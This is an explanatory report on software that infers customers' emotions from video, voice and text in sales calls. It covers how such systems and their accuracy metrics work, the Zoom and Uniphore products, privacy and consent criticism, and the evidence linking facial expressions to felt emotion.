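# Inferring customers' emotions from video, voice and text in sales conversations: accuracy, consent and privacy

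## How software infers a customer's emotions, and what accuracy means

Emotion recognition software assigns a person an emotion, or a score on an emotional scale, based on their face, voice, body or words. Companies run it on sales and service conversations, either live or afterwards on a recording. The output during a live conversation is called an affect signal and is usually a label with a number, such as "frustrated, 0.7".

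Sellers mainly want to know whether the customer is likely to buy. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes a hypothetical but typical product that tracks how much the seller talks and listens, notes when pricing comes up, and rates how positive the customer's language is as a clue to willingness to buy. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) lists uses in customer service, including calming a dispute as it happens, personalising replies and checking quality. Hume AI sells scores of this kind to software developers, and its *Expression Measurement API* documentation suggests using them to route or monitor a live call. Such documentation shows what is on sale, but not how well it works.

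*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 13 staff at a Chinese power company's call centre. An AI assistant there showed staff a live transcript of each call, with tags for the customer's emotion. Staff relied heavily on the transcript, but most ignored the tags. One said the system "merely judges by volume level" and often took a normal speaking volume for a bad attitude. Interviews with 13 people at one site cannot establish an error rate, and the researchers did not analyse the system's logs. Still, the complaint is a reason to ask whether such a system measures emotion or only loudness.

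### One moment of a sales call

Suppose a seller on a video call has just named a price. The customer lowers her brows a little, presses her lips together and says "Okay, that's fine", more quietly and slowly than before.

Hume AI's live service takes the sound as a continuous stream and the video as a series of still images. It detects speech in the sound and faces in each image, then returns a set of scores for each window of speech and each image. The output doesn't identify what the customer was reacting to, such as the price, so a person or another program has to decide which scores belong together and what prompted them.

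*OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that covers the usual steps in analysing a face. One model marks landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the mouth. Another estimates action units, the individual muscle movements that psychologists catalogued in the Facial Action Coding System, and can grade the strength of each from 0 to 5. The customer's lowered brow is one action unit and her pressed lips are another. Further models assign the whole face to a category such as anger or happiness, or place it on scales for how pleasant and how activated the person's state is. The paper classes muscle movements and expressions as observable behaviour, and the two scales as psychological state. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects action units, gaze and facial emotion in real time without specialised hardware.

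Software analyses the voice separately. Li (2025), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, lists the classic measurements as pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and duration, from which pace is calculated. Finer measurements include jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in frequency and amplitude from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Older systems calculated these measurements by formula and fed them to a classifier. Many newer ones instead use the internal representations of a large speech model that has learned general patterns from many recordings. Li found that such models transcribe speech well but often miss the cues in tone of voice that emotion recognition needs. In the example, software can measure the drop in energy and the slower pace. Whether they mean anything depends on how this customer normally talks, which a system has had little chance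 to learn if it is analysing her speech for the first time.

Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A simple text model looks up each word in a dictionary of emotional ratings and averages the ratings, while a language model takes the surrounding conversation into account. Some products stop at sentiment, meaning positive, negative or neutral. *A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Yeste and Rivas-Arévalo, 2026) gives the example of a message that sentiment analysis might classify as negative, and that emotion recognition would go on to classify as sadness, anger or disgust. Mistakes in the transcript carry over into either kind of score. Strong emotion makes transcription worse, according to earlier work that Li reviews, and call-centre staff told Qin and colleagues that the system often failed with strong accents and Cantonese. A text model is therefore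 more likely to misjudge an upset customer with a strong accent, even if it interprets text well.

### Combining face, voice and words

The customer's words are mildly positive, but her face and voice are not. Multimodal fusion combines such evidence into one estimate, and engineers do this in several ways.

Early fusion joins the measurements from face, voice and text into one list of numbers and gives it to a single model. The model can then learn combinations, for instance that "fine" in a flat voice differs from "fine" in a bright one. Aligning the measurements in time is difficult because a word, a change in pitch and a brow movement start and stop at different moments.

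Late fusion keeps the models apart until each has produced its own answer, then merges the answers by voting or by a weighted average. With invented numbers for the call above:

| Evidence | Neutral | Frustrated | Pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Voice | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Face | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Average, voice counted twice | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

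The system labels the customer neutral if it weights the channels equally, but frustrated if the designer counts the voice twice, though nothing about her has changed. Late fusion is easy to build and keeps working when the camera is off, but the separate models never learn how the channels relate to one another. Many deep-learning systems therefore give each channel its own encoder and combine the encoded versions before reaching a decision.

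The newest approach uses a single multimodal language model to interpret video, voice and text together. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes encoders that convert images and sound into a form the model can process alongside text. A written instruction sets the task, and the model generates its answer piece by piece. The answer may be a label, a set of scores or a paragraph of explanation, so a company can ask a new question, such as whether the customer is hesitating over the price, without training a new classifier. The survey describes showing how the visible and audible cues support the model's conclusion as an unsolved problem, and the model can produce a fluent explanation without showing this.

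Adding a channel does not always improve accuracy. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), a benchmark of large models, reports scores of 54.8 per cent for text alone, 55.6 for video alone and 47.2 for audio. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, gave an OpenAI audio model the transcripts of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, first alone and then with the sound. Adding the sound lowered accuracy from 59.7 to 58.0 per cent under a simple prompt, and from 60.6 to 54.0 under a more detailed one. On scripted sentences written to express a particular emotion, the sound raised accuracy from 81.4 to 90.7 per cent under the detailed prompt.

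Jing and Laban also measured how far the emotion in the words differed from the emotion in the voice. When the model had the audio, each standard deviation of extra mismatch raised its odds of error by 15 to 25 per cent in all three collections of speech they tested. Two other models showed no clear effect on the sitcom or on online video, one of them probably because it was too weak at the task for an effect to show. A seller would want help reading a customer who says "that's fine" but sounds as if it isn't, and this evidence suggests that at least one leading model is more likely to misread her.

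Whatever the method, the software usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1. Hume AI's current service has more than 400 labels for expressions in speech and returns only the scores that pass a cutoff. A seller may see the highest-scoring label as a tag beside the transcript. For an AI agent, the result has to be put into words. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, the help page for its previous service, suggests inserting a line such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated" into the language model's prompt. That line omits the scores, so it doesn't show how close the second-highest was to the highest.

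### Categories, scales and the people who supply the labels

The labels come from psychology. The best-known list, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, has six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Datasets often add "neutral". The list fits sales calls badly because it leaves out doubt, interest and impatience, which is partly why vendors use longer lists.

The alternative is to place emotions on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal (also called activation) from calm to excited, and dominance from feeling controlled to feeling in control. Li gives the example of hot and cold anger. Both are unpleasant and high in dominance, but hot anger is high in arousal and cold anger is low. These scales distinguish a shouting customer from an icily polite one, while a system with a single "angry" category treats them alike.

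A model learns to infer emotions from examples that people have already labelled. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes the standard datasets. Two of them use acted speech. IEMOCAP, one of the most widely used, has about 12 hours of dialogue between ten professional actors, and MELD is taken from the sitcom *Friends*. Two others are naturalistic, meaning that people speak spontaneously. CMU-MOSEI contains YouTube monologues, and MSP-Podcast has 151,654 clips of podcast speech. In all four, outsiders, typically three to five or more per clip, watched or listened and recorded the emotion they perceived. Their majority vote or average became the clip's "observer label". Self-reports, in which people say what they felt, are much rarer. In the survey's table of datasets, they appear mainly in laboratory studies of bodily signals, such as one in which 32 volunteers wore sensors while watching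 music videos and rated their own responses.

Voting also removes ambiguous cases. One well-known collection of emotional photographs kept only 25.9 per cent of its candidate images after a majority vote. A test built this way leans towards material on which observers agree, but live calls are not filtered like this.

### The numbers in which researchers report accuracy

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much labellers agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people each label the same 100 messages, and each calls 80 neutral and 20 angry. If they assigned those labels at random, they would differ on about 32 messages. If they actually differ on 16, alpha is about 0.5, even though they agreed on 84.

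Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, has a similar weakness when one emotion is much more common than the rest, as "neutral" usually is in customer conversations. If 80 of 100 messages are neutral and 20 are angry, a system that always answers "neutral" is 80 per cent accurate but detects none of the angry messages.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision (the share of messages given a label that should have it) with recall (the share of messages that should have the label that were given it), by the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If 80% of messages are neutral and the rest are angry, a system that labels every message "neutral" has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for "neutral", giving an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 for "angry" is 0. Its macro-F1 is therefore about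 0.44, even though 80% of its labels are correct.

A system that finds 15 of the 20 angry messages but wrongly flags 15 neutral ones also gets 80 messages right. Its accuracy is again 80 per cent, but its macro-F1 is 0.73. The two measures also differ in real results. In the *Friends* test by Jing and Laban, the audio model had an accuracy of 58 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.48 under the simple prompt.

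For scales such as valence, researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. It compares predicted scores x with rated scores y:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, σ their spread and μ their average. A CCC of 1 means that the predictions equal the ratings. An ordinary correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together, while CCC also falls when predictions are too high, too low or too closely bunched. If the ratings have a spread of 0.2 and a system's predictions are always exactly 0.2 too high, the correlation is 1 and the CCC is 0.67. A system that gives every customer the same score has a CCC of 0.

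All these figures measure agreement with a set of labels, and none of them reveals whose labels they were.

### Three claims behind the word "accurate"

A company that calls its system accurate may mean that the system detects an expression correctly, agrees with outside observers, or matches what the customer felt.

The most modest claim software can make is that it detected an expression, such as lowered brows, which a trained person can check on the video. According to Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, most algorithms that companies advertise as emotion recognition are built to detect expressions. Technology's Legal Edge contrasts "the candidate is smiling" with "the candidate is happy", a distinction that also matters under the EU's AI Act.

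Most published accuracy scores measure agreement with observers, because observers supplied most of the labels. Hume AI said that each score from its previous service reflected how likely an average human observer would be to use a given term for the expression, and was "not a direct readout" of what the person was experiencing. Its *Use case guidelines* tell developers never to assume a one-to-one mapping between experience and expression. A tool that agrees with observers could still be useful for sorting thousands of recorded calls roughly as a patient listener would. It is less obviously useful to a seller on the call, who is already observing the customer. The call-centre staff whom Qin and colleagues interviewed said they could easily recognise a customer's emotion themselves.

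Buyers of the software are most likely to hear that its output matches what the customer felt, and this claim has the weakest support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* summarises a major review by psychologists and computer scientists, which found that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. The review's lead author, Lisa Feldman Barrett, told The Times (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019) that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry. At that rate, a flawless scowl detector would miss about three quarters of the anger, and it would also flag customers who scowl because they are concentrating.

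*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models of voice and words trained on observers' labels can predict how speakers rate their own feelings. The models were trained on podcasts and tested on MuSE, a set of recorded monologues of about two minutes each, after which the speakers had rated their own state. Against observers' ratings of the monologues, the speech model reached a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.48 for activation and 0.42 for valence. Against the speakers' own ratings, it reached 0.03 and 0.26. The human observers had not matched the speakers either, with a CCC of about −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. Better engineering alone would therefore not close the gap, because even a model that copied the observers perfectly would not predict how activated the speakers felt.

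The same models predicted self-reported emotions much better on IEMOCAP, with a CCC of 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. But the speakers in IEMOCAP were actors, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them partly in the position of an observer.

Self-report is also an imperfect standard. Kang, a researcher interviewed in NYU News' *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, points out that scientists do not agree on whether "emotion" means a subjective feeling, a bodily response or something else. For a sales call, though, it is natural to check a claim about a customer's feelings against her own account.

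El-Tawil and colleagues did find conditions under which the models came close to it. They had a language model grade each recording from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered personally to the speaker. On the MuSE recordings with the top grade, the same model predicted the speakers' own valence ratings with a CCC of 0.8. At grades 1 and 2, the CCC fell to near zero. The researchers checked only a tenth of the grades by hand, and only for obvious errors, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, it is a problem for sales software, because a customer may well reveal how she feels when she talks about a family illness, but much of a sales call is about delivery dates and licence fees.

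## Video sales meetings: Zoom IQ for Sales and Uniphore's Q for Sales

In the spring of 2022 two companies launched software that scores how buyers react in video meetings. Uniphore, a conversational AI company with headquarters in California and India, announced Q for Sales on 1 March. Zoom, whose video service many sellers already used, announced Zoom IQ for Sales on 13 April. Uniphore's software analysed faces, voices and words during the meeting, while Zoom's analysed a transcript afterwards. Press reports confused the two products, and CBS News, in *More than two dozen human rights groups call on Zoom*, called Zoom's product "Q for Sales".

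### What Zoom's software had to go on

Zoom (2022) offered sellers an add-on that would suggest next steps, assess the risk to a deal and connect with the sales database Salesforce. The announcement didn't explain how the software judged a customer's reaction. *Zoom Launches a Conversational Analytics Solution* (Mitchell, 2022) gives more detail, from an interview with Josh Dulberger, Zoom's head of product for data and AI. After a meeting, neural networks extracted meaning from the transcript. Sellers could then read about the customer's reactions and possible complaints, the competitors mentioned, and their own selling skills.

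According to CBS News, Zoom calculated engagement scores from 0 to 100 using the balance of talking time, how long people took to respond and how often the speaker changed. Zoom's *Insights*, which documents a related tool for customer service, lists the same factors and adds that a sentiment score of around 50 is neutral. TechTarget's *Privacy groups urge Zoom to abandon emotion AI research* also mentions the number of questions a customer asked.

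None of this needs a camera, and the engagement score has little to do with emotion. A buyer who keeps interrupting to complain could score high because she talks a lot, answers quickly and makes the speaker change often, while a quiet buyer who has already decided to sign could score low. The sentiment score does depend on what people said, but for the customer who answered a price with "Okay, that's fine", Zoom's software would have had only those words, and perhaps the pause before them, to analyze.

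Zoom was still only researching how to use emotion recognition from faces and voices in later products, according to Tech Brew's *Zoom could soon add controversial emotion recognition features to its platform* (2022). The article summarises a report by the technology site Protocol. Zoom had cited studies to Protocol that suggested the field was improving.

### How Q for Sales worked

Uniphore acquired the technology in January 2021, when it bought Emotion Research Lab, a specialist in facial emotion recognition and eye tracking. When it launched Q for Sales, Uniphore (2022) promised to help sellers "read the room" during a video call. Sellers would get live cues, a replay marked with moments of peak and weak engagement, and a timeline of the customer's sentiment from the first meeting to the signed contract.

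In Uniphore's *How It Works*, Saurabh Saxena, a vice-president of software engineering, explains that the software splits each participant's video into 24 images a second, crops the face and places about 20 tracking points on it. A neural network trained on about a million images of people showing various emotions matches the position of the facial muscles to one of Ekman's six basic emotions. The software then estimates valence and arousal. On a page about transparency, Uniphore instead describes 200 facial landmarks and eight categories, which are Ekman's six plus confusion and neutrality. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the software.

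Other networks estimate valence and arousal from the tone of voice and, separately, from the transcript. They also estimate politeness, empathy, hesitation and talking speed. Saxena says nine or ten networks run at once, and that a meeting of five or six people lasting over an hour produces about 1.5 million rows of data, each with 40 to 50 values.

The software then combines all this into a single value for emotion. Saxena finds this step interesting because "your voice may be happy, but your expression may be angry", and the model has to merge the two anyway. But the seller can't see this conflict from the single value. A buyer with a cheerful voice and an angry face may get the same middling score as one who feels nothing in particular, although the seller should treat them differently.

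Q for Sales also sets a baseline for each person, since some people smile constantly and others have a permanent frown. This is sensible, but on a first call the baseline can come only from the call itself. If a buyer is annoyed throughout, the software could classify them as neutral.

Uniphore's *Real-Time Sales Assist* describes two views on the seller's screen, one that averages sentiment and engagement over the past 15 minutes and one that shows how they have changed in the past five seconds. According to Uniphore's *Dynamic View*, a warning appears when sentiment has been negative for 30 seconds, when engagement has been low for a minute, or when the seller isn't letting customers speak. The software also scores the seller. Uniphore's *Glossary* defines "Seller EQ" (for emotional intelligence) as a combination of the seller's sentiment, engagement, empathy and politeness, and how fast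 and how much they talk.

Uniphore's *What's New with Q* announced more uses for buyers' reactions. A company could test two versions of a presentation and keep the one buyers seemed to like better. The software could also tell apart people sitting in one meeting room, and an "Empathy Coach" would point out moments when the seller showed too little empathy.

Uniphore says that it trained and tested the system on sales meetings with people of different ages and ethnicities, in changing light, with and without beards and glasses. To check the system's accuracy, the company compared its results with the judgments of people who had watched the videos. This measures agreement with observers rather than with what buyers said they felt, and Uniphore's transparency page gives no figure for that agreement.

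Uniphore's launch announcement claimed, without giving a source, that "93% of all communication is non-verbal". The figure usually comes from experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1967, in which people judged a speaker's attitude from single words, tones of voice and photographs of faces. Mehrabian has said that it applies only when someone is talking about feelings or attitudes, so it does not apply to a conversation about licence terms.

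### The letter to Zoom

Protocol's report alarmed Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group. On 11 May 2022 it and 27 other organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Access Now, published an open letter to Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan. Fight for the Future's *Letter to Zoom on Emotion Analysis Software* (2022) asked the company to commit by 20 May to never adding emotion recognition.

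The groups called the technology pseudoscience, arguing that expressions often don't match the underlying emotions. They said it would discriminate against people with disabilities and some ethnic groups, because it assumes that everyone uses the same expressions, voice patterns and body language. They worried that employers and schools would punish people for "expressing the wrong emotions", and that the data would attract hackers and government agencies. They also called the technology manipulative, pointing to the sentiment analysis that Zoom was already selling to businesses as a way to close deals faster.

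Some of this overstates the evidence. The letter says that "experts admit that emotion analysis does not work", but supports this with the much weaker point that even humans sometimes misread each other. Most of the objections also concern software that analyses faces and voices, which Zoom hadn't released. But Caitlin Seeley George, a campaign director at Fight for the Future, told TechTarget that sentiment analysis of a transcript was troublesome too, because it might misread people with disabilities, people from other cultures and non-native English speakers.

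The campaign complained that the software misreads people's emotions, and also that it intrudes on them. Daniel Leufer of Access Now made the second complaint in the press release from Fight for the Future (2022), saying that even if the software "could accurately identify our emotions", it would have no place in meetings or lessons, because people's emotional states should be free from surveillance. Greater accuracy would weaken the first complaint but strengthen the second, because a buyer who is hiding her eagerness in order to get a discount has more to fear from software that can detect it.

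Zoom told CBS News that it had no statement, did not respond to TechTarget and declined an interview with Raconteur, a business magazine. On 29 June, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited the company to reply, but received no response (*Zoom did not respond to a letter*, 2022).

### Uniphore's defence

Uniphore answered its critics, who included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Its vice-president of AI, Patrick Ehlen, told Raconteur that people feared a computer system that could "read your internal emotional state with a high degree of accuracy", but that "there's no AI system that can do that". He called the technology too unreliable for very big decisions, but thought it could help a seller looking at a grid of tiny faces notice when the finance chief seemed interested.

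Ehlen told VentureBeat that Uniphore was reading the signals that people sometimes use to communicate about their emotions. If someone says "Nice day, isn't it?" in a sarcastic voice and rolls their eyes, both change the message. Ehlen's claim is reasonable, but it is much weaker than a claim to know what a buyer feels.

His colleagues claimed more. Umesh Sachdev, Uniphore's chief executive, wrote in *Sales Interaction Agent Puts Privacy and Security First* (2022) that Q for Sales calculates "the real-time emotional state of each participant", and that it collects the same kind of data as a human brain does, "with remarkable accuracy". Saxena wrote of gleaning "the actual emotion". A seller who had read Sachdev's post would have taken a negative score to mean an unhappy buyer, while a seller who had read Ehlen's interview would have taken the same score as a hint that the buyer's face or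 voice had changed.

Ehlen also told VentureBeat that Uniphore asked for consent before each call and let everyone on it opt in, rather than making them opt out. Uniphore's current guide describes a weaker arrangement. A recording bot appears in the list of participants, and anyone uncomfortable with it can tell the organiser, who can then stop the bot or ask that person to leave the meeting. A buyer would therefore have to object aloud in front of colleagues and a supplier, and might have to leave the negotiation. Whether European data protection law would accept either arrangement as consent is a separate question.

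He also said that Uniphore did not perform "facial ID or facial recognition". But according to Uniphore, the bot now identifies each participant's face and displays it next to their name, and Saxena says the software can follow people who change chairs or leave the room and come back. Matching a face within one meeting is different from searching for it in a database of strangers, but it is still more than most buyers would expect from a promise of no facial recognition.

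Uniphore told people about the analysis. Its competitor Sybill told participants that "the call is being recorded and notes are being taken" and left it to the user whether to mention AI. Sybill's chief executive, Gorish Aggarwal, whom Raconteur also interviewed, was more modest about the technology. He said nobody can tell from a face alone whether a person is fearful, angry or contemptuous, and that Sybill instead detected behaviour, such as nodding, with up to 95 per cent precision. At the time, both companies were still studying whether their products improved sales.

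### Both products today

Zoom IQ for Sales and Uniphore's Q for Sales are both still on sale under new names. Zoom explained in *Doubling down on AI-powered solutions for Revenue teams* that it renamed its product Zoom Revenue Accelerator because customers felt the old name didn't reflect its power. Zoom still says the software analyses transcripts of meetings and phone calls, and that the results include customer engagement and sentiment. The software handles one language at a time, so it may not properly transcribe a conversation that switches between two. Sellers can also track a client's sentiment from one conversation to the next, according to Zoom's *ZRA User Experience*.

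The biggest change is that Zoom's product now helps sellers during the meeting instead of only afterwards. In July 2026, Zoom made generally available live prompts that give the seller answers to objections, information about competitors and questions to ask (Zoom, 2026). Zoom doesn't mention emotion as a trigger for these prompts in its announcement.

Zoom's *Data Privacy and Security in ZRA* describes on-screen notices, a spoken notice for people who join by phone, and consent prompts that a company can choose to show before a meeting. An administrator can also block the analysis of meetings with particular outside organisations. A buyer's employer could therefore ask for its staff to be left out, so that they wouldn't have to object individually.

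Uniphore renamed Q for Sales to Sales Interaction Agent in an August 2025 update, according to its *Overview*. The product still analyses faces. Uniphore's *Revenue Operations* offers live analysis of "verbal, visual, and tonal cues" to find out a buyer's sentiment and engagement and help sellers refine their message.

### Does a face show what a buyer feels?

Uniphore's method depends on Ekman's idea that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the evidence for this in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the review that warned against inferring happiness from a smile. They agreed that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they found three problems with using this to infer emotions from faces.

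Facial movements are a limited guide to emotion because people who feel the same emotion often make different faces, and one facial movement can accompany several different states. Researchers have also not done enough to establish how far findings about this link generalise across cultures and situations.

Specificity matters most for a product that gives warnings. Suppose a seller spends 200 minutes in meetings with a buyer who is angry for 20 of them. At Barrett's rate of 25 per cent, the buyer scowls in 5 of her angry minutes. Suppose she also scowls in a tenth of the other 180 minutes, or 18, because she is reading small print or working out a price. Software that detected scowls perfectly would give 23 minutes of warnings, and she would be angry in only 5 of them, or 22 per cent. If she scowled in just one in a hundred of her other minutes, about three quarters of the warnings would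 be right. The share of correct warnings therefore depends heavily on how often buyers scowl for reasons other than anger, and they have many such reasons in a sales meeting.

In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled earlier studies in three meta-analyses of the link between Ekman's six emotions and their predicted facial expressions. When they counted only complete expressions, the average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the two always occurred together. Counting partial expressions as well raised the average to 0.23. The third analysis found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it. Disgust had the closest link to its expression and surprise the weakest. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions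 do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same results in their reply, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-occur With Predicted Facial Signals*. Their view is reasonable, since the averages are well above zero and a correlation of 0.30 is respectable in psychology. The rise from 0.13 to 0.23 also suggests that a strict definition of an expression misses some real expressions.

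Much of this disagreement is over the word "reliably". A correlation of 0.30 can be enough to show that emotions influence faces at all, but it is a poor guide to what one buyer feels at one moment. Squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in how strongly people felt accounted for about 9 per cent of the differences in what their faces showed.

The most ambitious defence of a link came from Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*. They used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries and to classify the situation in each video. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular situations, and these associations were about 70 per cent the same across 12 regions of the world. Alan Cowen, the lead researcher, later founded Hume AI.

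The study is good evidence that expressions are not random and have something in common across cultures. It doesn't show what the people in the videos felt, because nobody asked them. People at a wedding may smile whether or not they are enjoying it. The network also learned its categories from the judgments of English speakers in India, so its labels reflect how those observers saw the expressions.

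### Whether more channels and larger models help

Q for Sales uses more than the customer's face, and large multimodal models now take in video, sound and text together. Barrett and colleagues said a single photograph of a face lacks this kind of context, so adding it should help.

In tests so far, video and sound have helped less than one might hope. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *MME-Emotion*, a benchmark of more than 6,000 video clips and eight tasks, and tested 20 models on it. The best recognition score was only 39.3 per cent. Newer models probably do better. But in *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models*, video alone barely beat text alone, and Jing and Laban's audio model did worse on sitcom scenes with the sound than without it.

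These results don't show how much Uniphore gains from analyzing video. A system that combines channels may do better than any one of them, and Uniphore says it trained its own on real sales meetings. But a company considering such software could reasonably ask how well it scores without video. If words and voice alone do nearly as well, the company could leave buyers' faces out of the analysis.

Even a high score on such benchmarks would mostly mean that the software agrees with outside observers, and El-Tawil and colleagues found that observers' judgments were a poor guide to what speakers said they felt.

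### The polite buyer on a webcam

Unlike sitcom characters, buyers often don't want their feelings known. They are polite to a seller whose product they have already rejected, and they may hide their interest while negotiating the price.

Software that looks for smiles can mistake frustration for happiness, although Annette Zimmerman, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that computer vision is "very good at detecting obvious emotions like happiness and deep frustration". *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people were asked to act out frustration, and in 90 per cent of cases they did not smile. When an online form frustrated people for real by losing their answers, they smiled in 90 per cent of cases, though they reported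 feeling significantly frustrated. A system trained on acted frustration would have classified most of these people as happy.

In the same paper, Hoque and colleagues trained software on how smiles develop over time, and it told frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92 per cent accuracy. People who watched the frustrated smiles did worse than chance. So software can find information in a face on video that human observers miss, when researchers know what each person went through. This is a reason to doubt validation against observers, the kind Uniphore describes, because a system trained on those observers' judgements would have learned their mistakes.

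The task was also much easier than inferring a buyer's emotions on a sales call, because the software had to choose between only two states, both of which the researchers had deliberately provoked. A buyer may be bored, doubtful, hungry or worried about another meeting, and her feelings are probably mild most of the time.

Jason Bell, a marketing professor at Oxford's Saïd Business School, told Raconteur that many webcams are low quality, so even a great model gets a weak signal. A system that estimates engagement partly from video could also rate an interested buyer as bored because she looks away from the camera to read the proposal on a second screen.

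Detection of simple behaviour probably carries over best. Software may well be able to detect that someone nodded, or that four of six people had stopped talking by the twentieth slide, and a seller can check both on the recording. Averages over many meetings should also be steadier than a warning after 30 seconds, because random errors partly cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and buyers who smile politely through every presentation would cause one. A company that used their reactions to choose between two presentations might pick the one that drew more polite smiles.

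Telling buyers about the analysis may make it less accurate. Ehlen admitted to Raconteur that people may change their behaviour once they know they are being recorded, in which case "the AI is not going to work as well as it did before" and would need retraining. Retraining on observers' labels would not solve this, because observers can't see what a guarded buyer is hiding. Uniphore would have to ask buyers what they had felt, and buyers have good reason not to reveal that during a negotiation.

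## Spontaneous speech: the Interspeech 2025 emotion recognition challenge

Uniphore doesn't say on its transparency page how often its software agrees with human observers, but researchers have run a public test of such agreement for speech. In 2025, Interspeech, a yearly conference on speech research, hosted a contest in recognising emotions from spontaneous speech. The organisers, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part.

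The teams worked with clips from MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech. In Task 1 they had to give each clip one of eight labels: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral. In Task 2 they had to predict how listeners had rated the clip for valence, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 7.

All the labels came from observers. At least five people listened to each clip, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025). The listeners often disagreed, and they reached no consensus on 15,932 training clips, or about 19 per cent, according to *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues).

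The organisers left such clips out of the test, which made it easier than a live call. But they also made it harder by including 400 clips of each emotion, while the training data had 26 times as many neutral clips as fearful ones. A system that always answered "neutral" would have been right on only 12.5 per cent of the test clips.

### The scores

The organisers' baseline system, which used speech alone, had a macro-F1 (a score that counts every emotion equally) of 0.329, according to *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025). The system that won Task 1, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), reached 0.432. Its accuracy was also 43.2 per cent, more than three times what guessing would achieve, but it still chose a different emotion from the listeners on over half of the clips.

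Many teams came close to the winners. Dutta and colleagues finished fourth of 166 submissions with 0.418. One of their five models finished training only after the deadline, and the complete system then scored 0.440, more than the winner. Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, reported 0.398. Feng and colleagues found that a single system scoring just above 0.4 beat more than 95 per cent of submissions. The field had improved since a similar contest in 2024, when the best team scored only about 0.35, but several quite different designs scored about the same.

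The baseline was harder to beat in Task 2. Its mean concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.580, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the listeners' ratings. Lertpetchpun and colleagues won with 0.608. Liu, Gu and colleagues came third with 0.5955 (*Interactive Fusion of Multi-View Speech Embeddings via Pretrained Large-Scale Speech Models*). Their system did best on valence, with 0.67, and worst on dominance, with 0.49. Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025) had the best valence score in the contest, 0.695 (*Lessons Learnt*).

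Sellers probably care most about valence, the scale that covers whether the customer sounds pleased. A score of almost 0.7 is good, but it measures agreement with listeners' ratings. El-Tawil and colleagues also trained models on podcasts labelled by observers, and those models did much worse at predicting speakers' own ratings.

### How the leading teams did it

The leading teams started with large speech models such as WavLM and Whisper, then trained these models, or smaller networks on top of them, to recognise emotions in the podcast clips.

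Most teams also used the speakers' words. The test clips came without transcripts, so teams transcribed them with Whisper and gave the text to a language model. When Feng and colleagues tested their system on development data, adding text raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402. Liu and colleagues left text out because background noise causes mistakes in transcripts, and they still came third in Task 2. Text seems to help most with valence, which is how pleasant someone finds something. Tzeng and colleagues explain that people express valence more through their words, while arousal and dominance come across more in the voice.

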